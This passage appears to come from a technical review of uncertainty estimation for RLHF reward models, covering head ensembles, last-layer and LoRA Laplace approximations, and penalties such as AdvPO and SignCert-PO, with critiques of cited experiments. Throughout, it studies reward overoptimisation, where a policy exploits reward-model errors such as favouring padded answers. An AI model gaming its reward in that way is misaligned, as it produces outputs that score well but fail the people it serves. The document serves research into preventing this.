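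The standard practice is to show raters two random answers. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that practice reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best single-head method. If the heads had collapsed to the same scores, the system would have kept pairing the one top-scoring answer with a random one, so the gain is good evidence that the heads differed in useful ways. Performance levelled off at about ten heads.

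Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates directly, by scoring joint predictions for repeated labels on the same pair. These predictions can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, whereas either kind can lead to a prediction of 50% for a single label. If every head predicts 50%, the probability that two labels both favour y⁺ is 25%. If half the heads predict 95% and half predict 5%, it is 45%, because the first label is strong evidence about the second. The ensemble scored about the same as a single head on single labels, but much better on joint predictions.

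Later systems kept the heads and began training the policy as well. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses MLP heads on a frozen transformer, again with a penalty that keeps each head close to its initial weights, and *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty in its MLP ensemble. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with 100 trainable heads and 100 fixed prior networks. Training updates the backbone through a separate head that supplies the main score, but not through the ensemble heads. For each prompt, the system requests feedback on the pair of answers whose preference probability varies most across heads.

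Their system needed fewer than 20,000 simulated comparisons to match conventional training on 200,000. It also updates the policy continuously and adds a small positive term to each training signal to prevent a collapse in performance, so the tenfold gain isn't due to the heads alone.

An uncertainty estimate doesn't need to be as good for exploration as it does for protecting against overoptimisation. If every head overrates an odd answer, double Thompson sampling is likely to show that answer to a rater, and the rater's label then corrects the heads as far as their features allow. When a policy is trained against a fixed reward model, no new labels correct the error. Even for exploration, Dwaracherla and colleagues list modelling uncertainty only in the heads as a limitation, and Asghari and colleagues propose modelling it deeper in the network.

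### What sharing the backbone saves

Let M be the number of parameters in the backbone and L the number in a head. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the total as k(M + L) parameters for k separate reward models and M + kL for k heads on one backbone. The table applies these formulas to a 7-billion-parameter backbone with 4,096 features and linear heads, at two bytes per parameter.

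| Members | Separate models | Memory | Shared backbone | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 billion | 42 GB | 7 billion + 12,288 | 14 GB |
| 10 | 70 billion | 140 GB | 7 billion + 40,960 | 14 GB |
| 100 | 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 7 billion + 409,600 | 14 GB |

MLP heads add more parameters, but still very few. A head with two hidden layers of 128 units would have about 540,000 parameters here, so ten of them would increase the total by less than 0.1%. Scoring an answer takes only one backbone pass when the heads share a backbone, compared with k passes for k separate models. The saving matters most during reinforcement learning, when the policy and other networks also occupy memory.

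The memory needed for training depends on whether the backbone is frozen. A common setup with the Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes for every parameter it trains, or 112 GB for this backbone. Joint training needs that memory for one shared backbone instead of k separate ones. Freezing the backbone removes this requirement, and the stored features of 50,000 pairs would take up only 0.8 GB.

### Comparisons with separate reward models

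In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) report that three jointly trained linear heads work about as well as three separate reward models. Their proxy reward models and policy were 1.3-billion-parameter models from Meta's OPT family, and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model served as the gold standard. The training labels contained 25% noise. With one reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum of the three heads' scores prevented most of that decline, and taking the minimum over three separate models led to similar gold scores.

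The shared model trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data, while each separate model trained for three. When the separate models also trained for one epoch, their ensemble failed to prevent overoptimisation. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the shared design handles underspecified features better, but its three heads all use the same features. The length of training may also affect overoptimisation. A cleaner test would compare one head with three on backbones trained for the same number of epochs.

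Ahmed and colleagues trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, without a term to centre the scores, so one head may have consistently scored lower than the others, making the minimum just that head's score. Even with centred scores, three heads give a crude measure of uncertainty. The minimum of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below their mean, and a variance estimated from three scores has a relative error of about 100%. The results are also averages over only three random seeds.

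Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensemble disagreement was only weakly related to a reward model's errors. Ahmed and colleagues contrast their own result with this finding, and describe the earlier ensemble as separate heads on one backbone. Afrin and Shihab instead describe its members as models fine-tuned from the same language model. If they are right, the weak relationship is evidence about ensembles of fine-tuned models.

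Zhang and colleagues' results were less favourable to shared backbones. They compared three jointly trained linear heads with three separate reward models and with three LoRA adapters, all built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 judged the answers. The separate models and the adapters did best in best-of-n, and the adapters did best in reinforcement learning. Every ensemble beat a single reward model.

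On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, policies trained with linear heads averaged 4.20 ± 0.10 and those trained with adapters averaged 4.35 ± 0.12. If the margins are standard errors, as they are in the paper's graphs, the gap of 0.15 is about one standard error of the difference. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, the gap is about two standard errors. Either way, this isn't strong evidence that adapters are better.

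The same table has a row for the ensemble of separate models, with an average of 4.16 ± 0.14. But according to the text, the table covers policies trained by reinforcement learning, and this ensemble needed too much memory for that. Because of this contradiction, the row can't support a claim that heads match separate models. It may be a mislabeled result for a single reward model, in which case three linear heads improved the average by only 0.04, or it may come from another procedure, such as best-of-n.

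The adapters also had a different training schedule. The backbone first trained with linear heads on a noisy preference dataset, and the adapters and their heads then trained on human preferences. The linear-head ensemble trained on both datasets without this second stage, so the order of the data may explain part of the adapters' advantage.

Moreover, the main results use the mean of the three scores, which ignores disagreement. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation performed about the same. The experiment therefore shows that averaging the scores helps, but gives little evidence that penalizing their spread does.

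### Ten heads described as ten models

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that ten "independently trained" reward models disagree substantially about the same answers. Their appendix describes a head ensemble. They first trained one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a single linear head, then added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained only the ten heads, which have 20,480 parameters in total. Training took 51 hours for the first model and 7 hours for the heads.

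The variance of the ten scores for an answer ranged from about 3 to 14. The heads trained for only half an epoch, or 2,060 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001 that decayed over the run. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move about 0.01 if every step went in the same direction. If the heads used PyTorch's default initialization, their weights started at random values between −0.022 and 0.022. Much of their disagreement may then be left over from the random start, rather than evidence against the argument that linear heads collapse.

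Banerjee and colleagues showed that the heads disagree about the score difference between two answers, so the heads differ by more than a constant. Untrained random heads would also disagree about this difference.

They then multiplied each answer's KL penalty in reinforcement learning by the variance of its score. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty, and scored them with a larger reward model. Average scores were similar, at 0.34 and 0.31, but only 5% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the others.

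The ordinary penalty had a multiplier of 1, whereas the ensemble's variances averaged more than 4 on the benchmark answers. The variance-aware policies therefore probably faced a much stronger penalty overall, which would by itself make their results less variable. Training with a constant multiplier equal to the average variance would show whether the differences in variance between answers had any effect.

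## A probability distribution over the last layer

Linear heads trained to convergence on the same frozen features all reach the same weights, but other weights near that point fit the comparisons almost as well. A Bayesian head represents those alternatives with a probability distribution over its weights w. This distribution usually comes from the last-layer Laplace approximation, which needs only one trained head and sets the distribution's width from the curvature of the loss. The same curvature made the ensemble's heads converge.

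### Deriving the distribution

The derivation starts from a prior, which describes the weights before any comparisons come in. The standard prior gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the raters' choices. The negative logarithm of the product is, up to a constant, the regularised logistic loss L(w) that linear heads already minimise, so ordinary training finds the most probable weights, ŵ. The slope of L is zero there, and a second-order expansion gives

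L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at ŵ. The posterior density is proportional to e^(−L(w)), so under this approximation it is a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. Each pair's loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), with t = w · Δ and Δ = z⁺ − z⁻. Its second derivative in t is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), and the penalty adds λ in every direction, so

H = Σ p(1 − p) (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

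Here p is the probability that the trained head gives to the rater's choice. The score w · z is linear in w, so it is also normally distributed, with mean ŵ · z and standard deviation

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, derive the same sum from classical statistics, where it is the Fisher information of the comparisons. Each pair adds information only along the direction in which its two answers differ. It adds the most when the two answers are about equally likely to be preferred, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

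The calculation takes little memory or compute. For a backbone with 4,096 features, H has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 MB at four bytes each. Hahami and colleagues report that scoring an answer takes one pass through the network plus one matrix-vector product. If H covered all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a backbone computes two features, and the developer has 100 comparisons between answers whose features differ by (1, 0). Let λ = 1, and leave out the weights p(1 − p) for now. Each comparison adds 1 to the top-left entry of H, so H = diag(101, 1), and

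u(1, 0) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.10

u(0, 1) = 1/√1 = 1

The comparisons have pinned down the first feature's weight and revealed nothing about the second's, which still has its prior uncertainty.

Now suppose raters chose the answer with more of the first feature in 80 of the 100 comparisons. The trained weight on that feature is about 1.3, which gives a probability of about 0.8. Each comparison contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the top-left entry of H, which falls to 17, and u(1, 0) rises to about 0.24.

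*RewardUQ* leaves the weights out because they depend on ŵ. With the weights, a developer who keeps collecting labels would have to recompute the whole sum after every update, whereas the unweighted sum only needs the new pairs added. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so leaving the weights out counts every comparison at least four times too heavily. This makes u at most about half what it should be where data are plentiful and leaves it unchanged where there are none, so no single multiplier corrects it. The unweighted H also depends only on which answers the raters compared, so a vote of 50 to 50 gives the same uncertainty as a vote of 100 to 0.

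### Uncertainty about scores and about differences

If two answers to the same prompt have features z = (1, 3) and z′ = (0, 3), and H = diag(101, 1), then their scores have uncertainties √(1/101 + 9) and √9, both about 3. The difference between the scores, w · (z − z′), has a standard deviation of only u(1, 0), or about 0.10, because the second feature's weight, whatever it is, raises or lowers both scores by the same amount.

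A method that treats the two scores separately loses this cancellation. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each answer's score and combines the extreme ends of the two intervals to bound the preference probability. In this example, the first answer leads by 1.3. With intervals one standard deviation wide on each side, the lead ranges from −4.7 to 7.3, so the probability that a rater prefers the first answer ranges from 1% to 99.9%. Using the uncertainty of the difference instead gives a range from 77% to 80%.

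The problem is worst for features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic. These features are identical for two answers to the same prompt, so they contribute nothing to Δ, and their weights keep the full prior variance however many such comparisons raters label. This is another form of the undetermined constant C(x). Shen and colleagues found that the model learned more from raters' labels when some comparisons were between answers to different prompts. Those comparisons provide evidence about prompt-only features.

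Prompt-only features also affect the choice of penalty. If the second feature is prompt-only and has value 3, the answers (1, 3) and (10, 3) have standard deviations of 3.00 and 3.16, so a standard-deviation penalty hardly separates them. Without the shared feature, the standard deviations would be 0.10 and 1.00. The variances are 9.01 and 9.99, and their difference of 0.98 would be the same without the shared feature. For a Laplace posterior, the shared feature's contribution therefore cancels exactly under a variance penalty, while under a standard-deviation penalty it obscures the difference between the answers.

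### Comparison with ensembles of heads

On backbone C, which computes quality and length separately, linear heads trained to the end all settled on weights of (0.5, 0.5) and agreed about every answer. The Laplace approximation centres on the same weights but keeps the ambiguity. After 100 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit of both quality and length, and with λ = 1, the uncertainties are

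| Answer (quality, length) | u |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (2, 2) | 0.45 |
| Good (2, 1) | 0.78 |
| Padded (0, 4) | 2.86 |

The method finds the suspicious answer without training a second head, and the result doesn't depend on the learning rate, the number of steps or the random seed.

Two of the remedies for collapsing heads turn out to capture different parts of this uncertainty. Tying each head to its own random start, drawn from the prior, preserves the prior's uncertainty where data are missing. Training each head on a resample of the comparisons reproduces the noise in the labels. Near the optimum, the two-feature example with H = diag(17, 1) gives these standard deviations:

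| Method | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 0.06 | 1 |
| Resampled comparisons only | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both | 0.24 | 1 |
| Laplace | 0.24 | 1 |

The Laplace formula gives the spread that an ensemble with both remedies would approach as it grew very large, without the sampling error of a small ensemble.

Uncertainty also grows with distance in feature space. Multiplying z by ten multiplies u by ten, and the difference between two answers scales the same way. But in most transformers, a final normalisation step keeps the length of z roughly constant, so an answer with a high u mostly gets it from an unusual combination of features, as the padded answer does.

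The developer still sets the size of the uncertainty in such directions by choosing λ. If λ is 0.01 instead of 1, u(0, 1) rises from 1 to 10, while u(1, 0) barely changes. The prior plays the same role here as the scale of the random starts in an ensemble. It is also easy to scale the prior incorrectly in code. Many programs minimise the average loss per pair, in which case a penalty of strength λ corresponds to a prior term of nλ in H, where n is the number of pairs. The formulas in *RewardUQ* combine an average loss with a summed H and use the same λ in both.

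### Errors in the features

Suppose the backbone maps a bizarre answer to z = (1, 0). The formula gives it an uncertainty of 0.10, the same as for an ordinary answer with those features, because the formula uses only z.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this failure for Gaussian processes on top of a trained network. Gaussian processes are a family of Bayesian models that includes Bayesian linear regression. An unconstrained network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same point in feature space as familiar ones, which makes the Gaussian process confident about both. The paper argues that the training objective directly encourages this overlap. Preference training has a similar weakness, because its loss encourages features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones but not features that separate unusual answers from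 normal ones.

More comparisons increase the false confidence. Backbone A computes only the sum of quality and length, so it scores the padded answer 2.0 even though its quality is 0. In this example, the comparisons are between neighbouring training answers, whose features differ by 2.

| Comparisons | u for the padded answer | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 2.0 |
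| 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | 2.0 |

The uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. The error stays the same size, so it grows from about 4 standard deviations to more than 400.

A recent variant, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), makes both the features and the last-layer weights random. But it uses the features to represent ambiguity in people's preferences, and only the weights to represent epistemic uncertainty. Others have applied the Laplace approximation to adapter weights, which does let the features vary.

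### Choosing which answers to compare

A developer can use the shrinking of u to decide which labels to buy. The determinant of H measures how much the comparisons have narrowed the posterior. In the unweighted example, the determinant is 101. One more comparison along (1, 0) would raise it to 102, while a first comparison along (0, 1) would double it to 202. Picking pairs only because their predicted outcome is close to 50% would miss this difference, since two nearly identical answers also have even odds, and comparing them adds almost no information.

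Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design rules, applied to the last layer, were the most accurate and stable.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the Laplace approximation during training to choose which answers to compare. The policy and reward model both came from Pythia-70M, a very small language model whose head has about 512 weights. For each prompt, the policy generated several candidate answers. The system drew a random head from the posterior and took the answer that head scored highest. It then chose a rival by combining two criteria, one favouring high predicted scores and the other favouring answers whose probability of winning was most uncertain. PairRM, an existing reward model,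 stood in for the human rater, and the system updated its own reward model after every 200 queries.

The baseline compared two randomly chosen answers. After 1,400 comparisons it predicted 56.1% of held-out preferences correctly, averaged over three runs. The Bayesian versions scored between 57.7% and 59.7%, depending on the mix. With 3,500 comparisons the best version reached 63.5% and the baseline 54.9%. But this was a single run, and the baseline did worse than it had with 1,400 comparisons.

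The active selection probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimate. With the larger budget, the best version used the posterior only to pick the first answer and chose rivals without the variance criterion. The experiment lacks a control that compares high-scoring answers using ŵ alone. Cercola and colleagues describe the backbone as frozen, yet they trained the last two layers, about 6 million parameters. The features therefore changed as labels arrived, while the posterior covered only the head.

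### Penalising uncertainty from last-layer features

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a close relative of the Laplace formula to restrain a policy. They define an answer's uncertainty as

b √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), where M = λI + Σ z zᵀ

and b is a constant that the developer tunes. The sum runs over every answer in the preference data, whereas H uses the differences between paired answers. M therefore measures how familiar an answer's features are, and H measures how well the comparisons determine its score. The two can diverge sharply. If 100 comparisons all set an answer with features (1, 3) against one with (0, 3), the formula with M and b = 1 gives (0, 1) an uncertainty of 0.03, because the second feature is very familiar. With H the uncertainty is 1, because no comparison has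 tested that feature's weight.

Zhang and colleagues defend the focus on the last layer by arguing that pretraining on vast amounts of text gives the backbone general features, while the head depends entirely on the preference data. They cite studies in which networks that relied on misleading cues became much more robust after only their last layer was retrained on data without those cues. This is good evidence that useful features often survive in z, as they do on backbone C, but it doesn't show that they survive for answers a policy finds by searching for high scores.

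For an infinitely wide network, the theorem bounds a reward model's error by the formula above plus a constant that covers the error from the features. The paper drops the constant when comparing answers because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only an upper limit on the error from the features, which can be large for one answer and zero for another.

In their main test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, with 30% of the labels flipped. They then trained a policy with no KL penalty, to provoke overoptimisation, and recorded its answers every ten steps. The lightweight uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened, both on a dialogue dataset and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well on TL;DR, and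 enlarging it to five did not help. Uncertainty and the gap may be correlated partly because both grow as the policy drifts during training. The smaller models were also less accurate to begin with, so the result supports using one large model over several small ones at equal compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method used to estimate uncertainty.

Subtracting the uncertainty from each answer's score gave modest gains. GPT-4 judged the results, and human raters decided the cases where its verdict depended on the order of the answers. On 200 dialogue prompts, the penalised policy won 33.5% of comparisons against an unpenalised one and lost 27.0%, a gap within sampling noise. On 100 TL;DR prompts, it won 50% and lost 30%.

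Their full method, AdvPO, replaces the separate penalties with a single adversary. The adversary picks one head within a set distance of ŵ, measured by M, to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with a set of reference answers. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the references, the penalty works out as

b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

The joint penalty is never larger than the average of the penalties on the individual differences. Suppose half of a policy's answers differ from the references by (0, 1) and half by (0, −1). Each answer is uncertain on its own, but no single head can overrate both groups, so the joint penalty is zero. Using references also cancels any features they share with the policy's answers.

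On TL;DR, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons against the unpenalised policy and lost 18%. Most of that margin seems to come from the references, the answers that human raters had preferred. AdvPO won 55% and lost 39% against a policy trained with the same references but without the adversary. With 100 prompts, that is weak evidence of a difference.

### Testing whether the sign of an update is reliable

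Many reinforcement learning methods draw a group of answers to each prompt and compute each answer's advantage, its score minus the group's average score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward model mistakenly gives a bad answer a positive advantage, training reinforces that answer. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the last layer's weights would have to change to flip the advantage's sign.

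With a linear head, answer j has the advantage A = w · (z − z̄), where z̄ is the group's average feature vector. Moving the head by a distance ε changes A by at most ε‖z − z̄‖, so the smallest move that flips the sign is

R = |A| / ‖z − z̄‖

SignCert-PO assumes the worst head within distance ε of ŵ, separately for each answer. This multiplies the answer's advantage by 1 − ε/R, where R is the smallest distance from ŵ at which a head would give the answer zero advantage. The developer sets ε so that a chosen fraction of the answers in each batch have R below ε. For those answers the multiplier is negative, which reverses the update.

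Ono and colleagues compare this ball of possible heads with the Laplace posterior. Under the posterior, the advantage is normally distributed with mean A and standard deviation s = u(z − z̄), so its sign is wrong with probability Φ(−|A|/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the posterior gives A again, so the distribution changes nothing unless the developer also adds some form of pessimism. Replacing the ball with an ellipsoid shaped by H turns R into |A|/s.

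The difference matters when the comparisons cover some features better than others. Suppose raters preferred the answer with more of the first feature in 63 of 100 comparisons, and the answer with more of the second in 3 of 4. With λ = 1, the head gives both features a weight of about 0.5. Answers that exceed the group average by (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an advantage and an R of about 0.5, so SignCert-PO treats them alike. Under the Laplace posterior, the chance that the advantage has the wrong sign is below 1% for the first answer and 24% for the second. The ball is more practical when developers lack the preference data needed to compute H, as they often do for a reward model that someone else trained.

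The experiments used proxy reward models of the same size as the policy and a larger gold model as judge. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge preferred to a reference answer. Dr.GRPO is the ordinary training method without protection, and BSPO is designed to keep the policy close to behaviour that the training data cover.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
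|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Penalised ensemble of three models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO did best in two of these three settings and led by smaller margins in three others with larger models. Ono and colleagues had to write their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO, and they used the judge's verdicts to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a gold model could not do. Much of the gap on Pythia also depends on when in training the methods are compared. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% before collapsing to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%.

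Head uncertainty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Ono and colleagues sorted answers by the weight they received, the size of the advantage varied strongly, but the distance ‖z − z̄‖ hardly changed. They then replaced this distance with a constant, so that an answer's weight depended only on its advantage, and this version reached 54.3% on Pythia. Of the 39 points that SignCert-PO gained over Dr.GRPO, about 33 therefore came from giving less weight to answers whose rewards were close to the group average, and about 6 came from the features.

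They also prove that, to a first approximation, R is never smaller than the corresponding distance when the backbone's weights can change too, so a sign that looks safe under changes to the head may flip after a smaller change to the whole network. In practice, R had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a sign survived random noise in all the reward model's weights. But this test, like those of Wilson and colleagues, covered only weights close to those of a single trained network.

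## Uncertainty over adapter weights

A Bayesian head gives the same uncertainty to any two answers with the same features. Telling them apart requires letting the features vary, but a distribution over every weight in the backbone takes too much computation. LoRA adapters offer a compromise because they change the backbone through a small set of extra weights.

### How an adapter changes the features

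LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a trainable product BA to a frozen weight matrix W₀, so an input h produces

output = W₀h + BAh

The matrix A has r rows and B has r columns, where the rank r is small, often 8. If W₀ has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536 when r is 8. The layers above receive the corrected output, so the features z change too.

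Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model is identical to the pretrained one at first. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, put rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each attention layer of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Each set of adapters had 6 million weights and took up 30 MB, compared with 25 GB for the model.

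Backbone A, which computes only the sum of quality and length, shows what an adapter can do. Suppose a lower layer still represents q and l separately, and the matrix W₀ = (1, 1) adds them. An adapter that changes this matrix by (s, t) gives

z = (1 + s)q + (1 + t)l

With s = 1 and t = −1, the feature becomes 2q, and the head's weight of 0.5 turns it into a score of q. The model then scores every answer as backbone B does. Quality and length are equal in each training answer, so the training scores stay the same and the comparisons can't rule this change out.

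### The variance of a score

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which places a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights after ordinary training. Let θ be all the adapter weights and θ̂ their trained values. The score isn't linear in θ, so the method replaces it with its tangent at θ̂:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ̂) + J · (θ − θ̂)

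Here J is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the adapter weights. If θ has a normal posterior with covariance H⁻¹, the variance of the score is

Jᵀ H⁻¹ J

The last-layer formula is the special case in which only the head varies, since the gradient of w · z with respect to w is z. For preference data, the curvature also has the same form as before, with gradients in place of features:

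H = Σ p(1 − p)(J⁺ − J⁻)(J⁺ − J⁻)ᵀ + λI

On backbone A, the gradient with respect to (s, t) is (0.5q, 0.5l). After 100 comparisons between neighbouring training answers, with λ = 1, the standard deviations are

| Answer (quality, length) | Varying the head only | Varying the adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (2, 2) | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Good (2, 1) | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Padded (0, 4) | 0.45 | 1.48 |

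The head can't distinguish the padded answer from the ordinary one, because both have z = 4. The adapter makes the padded answer more than three times as uncertain. This works only because a lower layer still separates quality from length.

For 6 million adapter weights, H would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore correlations between different adapter matrices and approximate the curvature within each one by a product of two smaller matrices. The variance is then a sum over the adapter matrices, so with a fixed prior, including another layer can raise it but never lower it. Ignoring correlations between individual weights as well gave inconsistent results. Computing the curvature added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. Each new answer also needs a backward pass through the network to compute its gradient, whereas a Bayesian head needs only a matrix-vector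 product.

The result still describes only small changes to the weights of one trained model. If a unit outputs max(0, v) and v = −0.1 for some answer, its gradient is zero and it adds nothing to the variance, even though raising v by 0.2 would make its output positive. The adapter also limits which changes are counted. To first order, small changes dA and dB alter the weight matrix by (dB)A + B(dA), which covers about 65,000 of its 16.8 million directions, and another training run could have learned different ones.

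### Last layer against all adapters

Yang and colleagues compared applying the Laplace approximation to all the adapters with applying it only to the output layer's adapter. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on six sets of true/false or multiple-choice questions and measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence.

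They set the prior in two ways. In the first, they used only the training data and chose the λ with the highest model evidence, an estimate of how probable the prior makes the training labels. In the second, they held out 20% of the training data and chose the λ that best predicted the held-out labels. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, and its "No Laplace" column comes from the first setting.

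| Task | No Laplace | Last layer, evidence | All adapters, evidence | Last layer, held-out | All adapters, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.0 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Winogrande-medium | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
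| Average | 19.8 | 15.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

When the prior is chosen using the evidence, treating only the last layer as uncertain removes little of the overconfidence, while treating the full set of adapters as uncertain removes most of it. When the prior is chosen using held-out data, the difference nearly disappears, and each version does better on three of the six tasks. The full version still has a slightly better log-likelihood, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the correct answers, on all six.

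Yang and colleagues traced the gap to the size of the variances. With the evidence-based prior, almost all the variance in the full version came from the lower layers, and the last-layer version had far less total variance. Choosing the prior on held-out data corrected this by widening the last layer's prior until its variance was large enough. They point out that the resulting posterior is very different from what Bayesian inference would give, because it assigns uncertainty to the last layer that belongs in the lower layers.

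The experiment shows that last-layer variances can be much too small, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are largest for the right questions. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's outputs by one number chosen on held-out data, reached an average error of 6.4, close to both Laplace versions. Yet it can't make one question more uncertain relative to another, as a variance can. A penalty on reward depends on these differences in uncertainty between questions.

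The tests on unfamiliar questions don't clearly favour the deeper layers either. Yang and colleagues took the model trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on exam questions in four subjects. With the evidence-based prior, the full version had the lower calibration error in every subject. With the held-out prior, the last layer did:

| Subject | Last layer, held-out | All adapters, held-out |
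|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Engineering | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Law | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Health | 15.3 | 17.6 |

The reported spread across runs is 0.0 for both versions, which suggests that each was run only once, so the smaller gaps mean little. A reward model's developer can also use held-out comparisons to set the prior, but the answers in those comparisons won't resemble the ones found by searching for high scores.

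*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) later compared Laplace-LoRA with other methods on Qwen3 models and found its performance inconsistent across datasets. Laplace-LoRA also needed far more memory than the others to make predictions, and the 1–5% figure for fine-tuning doesn't include that memory. A reward model should need less, since it has one output to differentiate instead of one per answer option. Bayesian adapters in general helped most when training data were scarce, and on the largest training sets they did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

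Newer methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning instead of adding it afterwards. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their method reduces calibration error by up to 84% on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters and needs about 1.2 times the resources to train as ordinary LoRA.

### Penalising adapter uncertainty in a reward model

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models and tested whether this reduced overoptimisation. The gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on human preferences. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of instructions and responses. It generated two answers to each training prompt, and the gold model labelled the better one. The proxy reward model was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained on these labels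 with rank-8 adapters.

For the test, the policy wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. This one collection gives the results of best-of-n for every n up to 12,500. If the N answers to a prompt are in order of proxy score, the answer in place i from the bottom wins a random draw of n with probability

(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n)

Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score. At n = 12,500, only the top answer to each prompt counts.

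Yang and colleagues tested both the standard-deviation and the variance penalty, with a multiplier k between 1 and 10 in the main tests. Without a penalty, the single model's gold score rose and then fell as n increased. With either penalty, Laplace-LoRA did considerably better, and the penalties grew with n, as expected if stronger selection leads to answers further from the training data. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of values, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely.

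The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better. That would fit the earlier finding that uncertainty common to all answers to a prompt cancels under a variance penalty but not under a standard-deviation penalty. Values of k above 10 hurt the standard-deviation version more, but the same k doesn't penalize uncertainty equally in the two versions. At k = 30, a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers an answer's score by 3 points under the standard-deviation penalty but by only 0.3 under the variance penalty.

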